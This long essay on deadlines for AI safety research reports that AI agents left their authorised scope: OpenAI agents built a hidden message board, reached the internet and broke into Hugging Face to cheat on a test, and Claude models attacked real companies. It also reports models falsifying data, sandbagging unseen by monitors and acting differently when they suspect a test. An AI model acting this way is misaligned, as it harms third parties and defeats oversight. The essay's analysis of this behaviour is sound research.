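An agent stays within its authorised scope if it does only what its user and operators have allowed. OpenAI expanded its tests of this after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In several of the new tests the agent runs into an obstacle, and the testers watch whether it stops or looks for a way round. These are some of the results, for both models without OpenAI's outer layer of safeguards:

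| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an off-limits system planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer that has refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended result in office software, despite instructions on when to ask first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a rate of 48% for Sol on the planted system. The 55.4% figure is for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

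OpenAI writes that a well-aligned model should leave the planted system alone however often its legitimate attempts fail, and should respect the warning in every case, which effectively sets a target of zero violations. In this test, Astra reached zero on the planted system but failed to respect warnings in 19% of cases. These were mostly low-stakes situations. Still, the fall from 64% to 19% is 1.75 halvings, and reaching 0.1% would take more than four further releases with the same proportional gain.

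OpenAI also estimated how often serious breaches would occur in ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Sol and Astra produce the next step in a simulated version of each. A monitoring model flagged any step that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73 flags of this severity or higher (0.135% of tasks), and Astra received 34 (0.063%). In one case, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, but it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

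The rate is already below 0.1%, but whether that is low enough depends on how much work the agents do. A million tasks a day would produce about 630 such steps. Flags for searching for passwords and keys increased from Sol to Astra, although flags in most other categories decreased.

Testers outside OpenAI got mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol and Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more clearly prohibited it, Astra did so in two of 500. OpenAI similarly attributes much of the misbehaviour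 in coding to models assuming they may do whatever nobody has explicitly forbidden.

Astra never attacked the planted system in OpenAI's test, but in the institute's simulation it went after outside targets in 12% of runs under the vaguer rules. A model's score of zero on one test of whether it stays in scope is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

### Is the measured improvement real?

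In his March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, Barak wrote that the most important good news in AI safety was that models showed no very significant scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals) or collusion. As long as models don't scheme, developers can use one model to monitor another. He added that if models did scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because they already understand a good deal about their situation.

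Critics replied that Barak was confusing detected misalignment with actual misalignment. He answered with four more sketched graphs, using "alignment" to mean how well models follow the intent of their instructions, including the developer's general rules. In graph A, which he thinks describes the present, models become better aligned as they become more capable. Tests and monitoring miss some failures, so observed alignment is higher than actual alignment by a limited amount. One critic took graph B to show a world in which models get worse and developers can see it. Barak thinks graph B could still come about and that people need to watch for it.

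In graph C, which shows what some of his critics fear, models develop long-term goals as they become more capable, stop trying to follow instructions, and are clever enough that nobody notices. In graph D, models already have such goals and hide them, and people find out too late. Good test scores fit A, C and D equally well, so another drop in the failure rate does little to show which graph is right. More useful evidence would show whether models behave the same when they don't think anyone is testing them, and whether the monitors can still see what they are doing.

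Some of that evidence favours A. OpenAI built the tests with the reviewer and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers. Its jailbreak tests also used attackers that had played no part in training. On coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

The rest of the evidence is less reassuring. In the reasoning it writes before acting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests the figure was 50.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. The UK institute had the same problem with its simulated hacking test, because Astra often correctly suspected that the environment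 was fake and may have attacked only for that reason.

The notes have also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in them than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it instructs the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. But the monitor that counted severe flags on the Codex tasks also relied on these notes. If it caught every severe breach by Sol but only half of those by Astra, the real totals would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. Nobody knows what share it actually caught. Highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without the notes, which limits how many of the worst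 cases a monitor could miss, but OpenAI says that subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake.

One critic argued that companies train away whatever misalignment they can see, so over time their models will look aligned whether or not they are. OpenAI's work on sycophancy shows how that could happen. A model rewarded for a good sycophancy score may become less sycophantic, or it may become sycophantic in ways the score doesn't pick up. The trials with real users are some reassurance, but they could miss the same things if they relied on similar scoring. Tests built after training partly answer this critic, because they catch a model that has only learned to pass the old tests, but they would miss one that can tell whenever it is being tested.

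The timetable depends on how large the gap between measured and actual failures is, and on whether it is growing. Suppose the grid company's agents make eight times as many false reports as its tests detect. The company then needs three more halvings than it thinks, and at eight months each, the default date moves from month 51 to month 75. The agents still reach the target rate, as they would in Barak's graph A, but two years later. Now suppose the gap also grows, so that the actual number of false reports is eight times the measured number now, 16 times in eight months and 32 times in 16 months. The measured rate then halves on schedule while the actual rate stays the same. The company's test results would be the same in both cases.

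## What sets the deadline?

The electricity company knew exactly when its deadline was because it knew when it would hand over the controls. The deadline for safety work can come well before AGI, though people who discuss the timing of this work often treat AGI's arrival as the deadline. A system can do serious harm long before it matches people at most intellectual work. For example, an agent that is very good at breaking into computers could do serious harm if it were connected to the wrong network.

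A developer starts using a model while training and testing it, sometimes months before anyone outside the company sees it. Customers start using it when it is released. Later, other developers publish models that have similar abilities and that anyone can download and alter. So one dangerous ability can have an internal deadline, a release deadline and a spread deadline, and different safety properties matter at each. Hacking is the best-documented case, because events in 2026 give rough dates for all three.

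### Internal use

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. Training began in May or June. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server, and agents gradually turned the server into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet.

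A team at OpenAI noticed signs of both in late May, but when that server failed in early July, the people who dealt with the failure didn't know how far the problem went. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the company's hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, then gained administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July.

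Several safety properties failed at once. The agents left their authorised scope in order to cheat. They also kept going when a task looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents also accepted instructions from one another too readily. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part. Most of those that continued already had the right answers, but they expected the scoring to check how they had found them. The scoring didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

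OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Waiting for a more capable model would have been the wrong way to address these behaviours.

However, OpenAI already had better safeguards for its customers, which it left off in these tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a test it built afterwards, running a model with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At least part of this exposure gap came from leaving existing safeguards off, and turning them on takes much less time than solving an open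 research problem.

Most of that account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June.

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic reported similar events in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding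 between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It had correctly noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, broke into a company's application and stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

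Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish this. If the pattern holds, it favours waiting, though the newest model stopped only after it had broken in. Mythos 5 wrongly suspected that it was being tested, which helped to cause the harm. A model's suspicion of a test can therefore contribute to harm as well as make its good scores hard to trust, as it does with Astra.

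Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, far below the 0.1% that the electricity company was willing to accept. That rate still led to three break-ins because Anthropic runs so many tests. Anthropic found the April case only in late July, and the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't detected anything. The internal deadline for staying within scope had therefore passed by April 2026, about three months before Anthropic knew.

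In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that protection against a model's own unauthorised actions must cover internal development as well as release.

### Release and capability thresholds

Before releasing a model, the leading developers check it against a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A capability threshold is the point at which stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

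OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. Both refer to zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model counts as High if it can develop working remote zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It counts as Critical if it can develop zero-day attacks of every severity against many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

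In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to reach that level soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it was still developing. It confirmed the Critical rating, its first, on 1 September, about seven months after releasing its first High model.

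A threshold gives a date for a dangerous capability but doesn't set how good a safety property has to be by then, and the property can still fall short. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks, Sol, a High model, refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so about one request in 12 still got past Astra itself. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable because other safeguards surround the model and only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced hacking abilities.

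Relying on one company's thresholds can also set the deadline too late for the world as a whole. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. OpenAI first gave a model its Critical rating about five months later. The two companies use different standards, and Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders. But if Mythos Preview's abilities were close to OpenAI's Critical level, someone who planned around OpenAI's announcements would have set the deadline too late.

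### Spread to open models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can't monitor its use, ban users or recall it, and users can often train away its refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, states that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

How long this takes depends on how far open models are behind closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since 1 January. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least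 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it calls its data imperfect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

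The UK AI Security Institute measured the lag for hacking alone in a July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It compared GLM-5.2, an open model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out an attack in many steps, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

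These tests cover only hacking, and the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The institute gives less weight to the network results because it ran fewer of those tests. It also warns that the figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but scored well behind it at building attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells competing models, but Irregular's tests also suggest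 that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported on 30 October that the model refused none of 13 hacking scenarios and completed three, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. It also repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing code from memory, so it failed to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests.

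Newer estimates suggest that the cyber lag persists. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is at the upper end of the institute's range from July, though the two estimates used different methods. The lag is still short enough to matter for defenders. According to Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

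For jailbreak resistance, the spread deadline limits what direct work can achieve. Even if researchers made the leading closed models impossible to jailbreak, attackers would still get a given level of hacking ability once an open model reached it, perhaps four to seven months later. The fix would keep attackers that far behind the newest models, giving defenders time to repair their systems. If the lag stayed the same, open models would reach Astra's level between January and April 2027.

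### Setting the dates against a research project

The work also has to finish in time. These are the intervals so far:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access at OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in | 46 days |
| OpenAI's first High model to its first Critical model | 208 days |
| Open models behind closed ones, general ability, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
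| Open models behind closed ones, hacking, by the UK institute's estimate | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models behind closed ones, hacking, by Barry's estimate | 6 to 7 months |

Research projects have no standard length. If the research takes a year and getting the result working in deployed models takes another six months, the lead time is 18 months. A project that began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released its first High model, would then finish in August 2027, 11 months after the Critical rating and about four months after the latest of the rough dates for open models. To be ready by 1 September 2026, the work would have had to start in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3.

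With a lead time of six months, the same project would have finished on 5 August 2026, less than four weeks before the Critical rating. Leike reported that simple changes to training produced large gains within about six months, so that lead time is plausible for some kinds of work. But the project would still have finished too late for the Anthropic test runs in April.

A threshold therefore gives useful warning to a team that only has to extend existing safeguards, as OpenAI did with its monitoring after July. If a property still needs basic research, a project that starts when the developer announces the threshold will probably miss the release deadline and may miss the spread deadline too. The researchers would have to start earlier, based on a forecast, while the dangerous capability was still some way off.

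### Are the thresholds too cautious?

Developers may declare a danger before it arrives. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, it called the step precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). The UK institute found some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April. If the real danger began then, the February date was two months early, which makes little difference to an 18-month project.

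The incidents also did limited damage. OpenAI says the break-in exposed limited private data at Hugging Face and didn't affect OpenAI customers' data. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions had wrongly told the models that nothing around them was real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern, although it thinks the risk is no longer hypothetical.

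Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The sceptics' evidence mainly concerns the yearly rate of disaster during the gap, λ in the grid example. It is less relevant to when the gap begins, because the deadline depends on whether a system *could* do serious harm. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers, but they had administrator-level access and could have done far more damage with a different aim.

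The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about λ. Almost nine months passed between the first High model and the end of October 2026 without one. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance of that is e^(−0.05 × 0.75), or about 96%. At ten times that rate, it is still about 69%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of about 42%.

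## What changes if powerful AI arrives soon?

Many people who work on AI safety have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do most human intellectual work, or cause great harm, within a few years. Short timelines can be a reason to start safety research at once, but if progress is fast, the better models that would fix a safety problem without dedicated research will also arrive sooner. Whether short timelines strengthen the case for starting now depends on which dates faster progress brings forward.

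### Faster progress moves the danger and the fix together

Suppose a research group tracks AI progress on an index of general ability, like the one Epoch AI uses to compare open and closed models. Suppose also that agents become able to do serious harm once the index has risen 15 points from today's level, that companies deploy them immediately, and that capability progress alone makes them truthful enough to remove the danger once the index has risen 30 points. If the index rises 15 points a year, the danger arrives after 12 months and ends after 24. At 30 points a year, it arrives after 6 months and ends after 12, so doubling the speed halves the period of danger from 12 months to 6.

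The group's own project would take nine months from the first experiment to a fix that works in deployed agents. Unless AI systems do much of the research, it will take that long however fast the index climbs. In the slower case, the project finishes three months before the danger arrives. In the faster case, it finishes three months after the danger arrives but three months before the default fix. The project would be on time if the index climbed by up to 20 points a year. Above 40 points a year, better models would solve the problem first.

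With the grid example's 5% yearly chance of disaster, the risk without the project is 4.9% at the slower speed and 2.5% at the faster one. The project reduces these risks to zero and 1.2%, respectively. Faster progress is therefore safer only if nobody works on the problem. This assumes that the danger depends only on how many months the gap lasts. If companies deploy fast-improving agents more widely, a six-month gap could be as dangerous as a twelve-month one.

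The danger can also arrive early for reasons other than speed. Agents might need only 7.5 more points to do serious harm. Or the default fix might depend partly on the calendar, for example because developers need two years of real incidents to learn from. These are the results for the same nine-month project:

| Situation | Danger arrives | Default fix arrives | Gap | Exposure the project removes |
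|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 30 points a year | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 15 points a year, danger only 7.5 points away | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months | 15 months |
| 30 points a year, default fix takes two years at any speed | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months | 15 months |

In the last two situations, the project is three months late but removes more exposure than in the first, where it is on time. The reason for expecting danger soon therefore matters. If everything is speeding up, better models will follow quickly and direct work has little time to add anything, but if the danger arrives sooner and the fix from better models doesn't, direct work is worth more than before.

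Jailbreak resistance is probably like the last row, because it has depended much more on money and effort than on capability. If so, faster capability progress would make the attacks arrive sooner, but not the defence.

### Planning around an early deadline

A research group usually doesn't know its deadline in advance, so it has to plan with probabilities. Suppose the default date is 36 months away and the group thinks the deadline could fall in month 12, 30 or 60. Its project again takes nine months.

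| Deadline | Probability | Exposure the project removes | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 20% | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| Month 30 | 30% | 6 months | 1.8 months |
| Month 60 | 50% | None | None |

If the deadline is month 60, better models solve the problem two years before anyone needs the solution, and the group has wasted its work. On average the project removes 6.6 months of exposure, and 73% of that comes from a deadline the group considers unlikely. If the group had planned around the most likely deadline, it would have dropped the project. This is the argument for acting as if the deadline were early. A group can accept it without believing the deadline is early, as long as it believes the work matters most in that case.

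*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) similarly argues that, other things being equal, people should work on existential risks earlier and prefer those that might come early. One reason is that it is uncertain when each risk will arrive. Cotton-Barratt also expects extra work to bring diminishing returns and more people to work on these risks in the future, so a risk that comes late will get attention anyway. He considered scenarios where AI comes soon relatively unlikely, but thought people might be investing too little in them because there would be no time to deal with them later.

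A near deadline may, however, leave too little time to achieve anything. With a year to go, a developer may have already settled its training plans and have no staff free to add a new method. Suppose the chance that developers adopt the group's fix is 25% if the deadline is month 12 and 75% if it is month 30. The month-12 deadline then contributes 1.2 months to the average and the month-30 deadline contributes 1.35, so planning only for the earliest date would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake if the earliest date were very unlikely. At a probability of 5% instead of 20%, that date would contribute 1.2 months even if adoption were certain.

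A deeper objection is that the default date may move with the deadline. The table holds it at month 36 for every deadline, but if the deadline is early because progress is fast, the default fix comes early too. Suppose the default date always falls 20% later than the deadline. The three gaps are then 2.4, 6 and 12 months long, the project removes 8.3 months on average, and 72% of the benefit comes from the latest deadline. The claim that scale will have solved the problem by the time a late deadline arrives therefore needs evidence that the two dates move independently.

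The argument about early deadlines still gives a reason to start now, but a weaker one. If the deadline is month 60, a nine-month project can begin any time up to month 51 and still be ready. If the group waits a year, it finishes in month 21, which is early enough for a deadline of month 30 or 60. If the deadline is month 12, waiting loses nine months of protection if the default date stays at month 36, and 2.4 months if the default date has moved earlier. Weighted by the 20% probability of that deadline, the expected loss is 1.8 months in the first case and about half a month in the second. Only the early deadline makes starting this year better than starting next year, and how much better depends on why the deadline is early.

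### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. He had 25 to 35 years in mind because, at the time, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers gave 2050.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. Ord's example is a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer and then learns that AI wasn't the main danger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ren and colleagues have that last worry about truthfulness. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth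 of the expected value of the same research done later.

Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and changing it. It is best done early, because a correction made sooner improves all the work that follows. For a problem that scale might solve, the most useful course setting is to measure whether scale is solving it, and by when. That could take much less work than solving the problem, and it would help other researchers decide whether to stay. Ord accepts that some early specialist research is necessary for this purpose.

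Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, better management or political influence. The earlier people make these gains, the longer they benefit. A team that studies sycophancy in today's models may find that its results don't apply to the next model, but it keeps its skill at building tests and training methods.

Growth means using work now to get more work later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours later. At a growth rate of 20% a year, that takes about 25 years. After two years, the hour has become only 1.44 hours. Short timelines therefore remove most of this benefit, and they leave less time to use new skills.

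Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before beginning the next, as when building the storeys of a skyscraper. If research has many such stages, more people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect. He noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh the effect against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

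Serial depth is the only direct reason to start early on the solution to a problem that scale would eventually solve. Course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to start early because of what the work teaches or whom it attracts, and those benefits remain even if better models make the solution obsolete. But a team can also learn skills and recruit people while working on a problem that scale won't fix, so these three may also be reasons to choose a different problem.

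In 2014, Ord advised building general resources first and leaving most direct research until later. The same reasoning leads to different advice when the danger is a year or two away. Researchers can test the systems involved, so they can better judge which work will be useful. Efforts to grow the field have little time to produce results, and projects whose steps must be done in sequence may not finish in time.

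### Research that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, thinks serial depth is the main constraint. He was answering researchers who say their work does good overall because, although it makes AI more capable, it helps safety even more.

In an invented example from Soares, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers could split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces, and adding researchers wouldn't shorten any of them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would make success impossible, even if doing so got all 900 person-years of divisible work done.

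He considers studying the behaviour of existing models among the easiest work to divide among researchers, since many people can make observations at the same time. Theoretical work is among the hardest to divide, especially when it needs the right concepts before anyone can ask the right questions. He compares it with general relativity, and with mathematics that had to wait for a new generation trained on the old ideas. Much current safety work falls somewhere in between.

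People who disagree with Soares expect far more talent and money once a dangerous system exists to study. He agrees that researcher-years may become plentiful, but he expects only a handful of calendar years to remain by then, if people are lucky. In his example, the work that can be divided among researchers takes at least five years however many people join, and the rest still takes 25.

The weak point is the 25-year figure, which he made up to illustrate the idea. Ord's figure of a couple of years is also a rough impression, from a different kind of work. If each stage takes two years, a late start would still be a problem when the deadline is one year away, but would hardly matter when it is ten years away.

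*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* offers another reply, which is that nobody needs to finish the sequence before advanced AI arrives. Researchers can hand unfinished work to AI systems that assist with research or carry it out themselves. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This reply depends on the quality of the work handed over. A mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction, and people in a hurry might not notice.

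Soares's argument also applies more to some safety problems than to others. Models became more truthful, less sycophantic and more resistant to prompt injection through training methods that developers could test on existing models, often within months. That work is close to the divisible kind he describes. His argument is stronger for problems where nobody has a method to test, and scale may also be least likely to solve those problems.

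### How fast should a funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, which the paper estimates at about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, meaning a say in how companies and governments develop AI, and earns a return on the rest.

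Research spending has diminishing returns within a year. They estimate that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), so spending $100 million in each of two years produces much more than spending $200 million in one. Returns on influence spending diminish faster, with a doubling producing only 15% more, and half of the influence fades in about 2.8 years. Saving everything for a last-minute effort is less useful because of these diminishing returns. But they also assume that unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%, which favors waiting.

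The stocks of research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. It is nearly flat when the world is very unprepared, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does, and d is a discount rate for other events that could make the work irrelevant. They set d at 2% a year. A computer then searches for the best schedule.

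Cook and Corlouer did this for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. An easy problem was one where AGI had a 25% chance of going well if it arrived in the year they wrote, 2022. The chance was 10% for a medium problem and 4% for a hard one. These are the average shares of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
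|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges reflect slight differences among their own figures for the hard cases. Overall, they advised spending at least 5% of capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

Timelines change the answer most when the problem is hard. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is expected in 2030, but slower spending if it is expected in 2040 or 2050. The reversal is probably due to the S-shaped curve relating spending to the odds of success. Early money barely improves the odds on a hard problem, so a funder with decades to spare does better to save until they have enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Eight years is too short for that.

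The benefit of good timing also varies. If the median forecast for powerful AI is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39% better than steadily spending 4% of capital a year. If the median is 2050 and the problem is hard, it does less than 2% better.

The model's inputs are shaky. It has around 40 adjustable settings, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of the starting money relied partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. With half the starting money, the best achievable value of U falls from 31.7% to 21.9%, and a poorer funder should generally save more at first. When Cook later let almost all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change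 once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These results roughly support the advice to spend at least 5%, but not the higher figures.

A second version of the model replaces money with general capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which grows if the funder leaves it alone. In that version, a community should at first use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work if it expects AGI around 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it expects AGI around 2030. These results are closer to Ord's advice to build first.

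The model has no good way to include research that the funder doesn't pay for, and this gap matters for problems that scale would solve. Cook and Corlouer consider it the model's biggest limitation, especially for people with long timelines. They write that if others do a great deal of the research, the funder's schedule doesn't matter. As a rough correction, they suggest raising the discount rate to reflect the chance that others solve the problem first. At 2% a year, success in 20 years counts for 67% as much as success today, and at 5% it counts for 37%.

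They also found that a higher discount rate means spending faster now. A chance that better models will fix a problem later is therefore a reason to spend that problem's money sooner, though not to spend more in total, because the cases where the money can still help are those where AGI arrives early. Money for a problem that scale will probably fix may do more good elsewhere.

The calculation doesn't require an exact date. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compares a view with a 2027 median for AGI with one that has a 2039 median. Someone who was nearly certain of the later date and then became convinced of the earlier one could improve the outcome by about 40% by changing plans. The opposite correction improved it by about 20%, though in the hardest cases people wrongly sure that AGI was close gained the most. Revising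 the schedule gained people almost nothing if their confidence in either view changed by less than 10 percentage points.

### What forecasters expect

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord returned to the subject and collected recent forecasts. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very advanced AI. The forecasts refer to different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable:

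| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
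| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an earlier date than any of these, saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Forecasts as a group have also moved closer. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years to about five.

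The individual forecasts are also very wide. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that his milestone arrives by then. He gives a 10% chance that it comes after about 2050. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He concludes that people should plan for the whole range rather than pick a side between short and long timelines.

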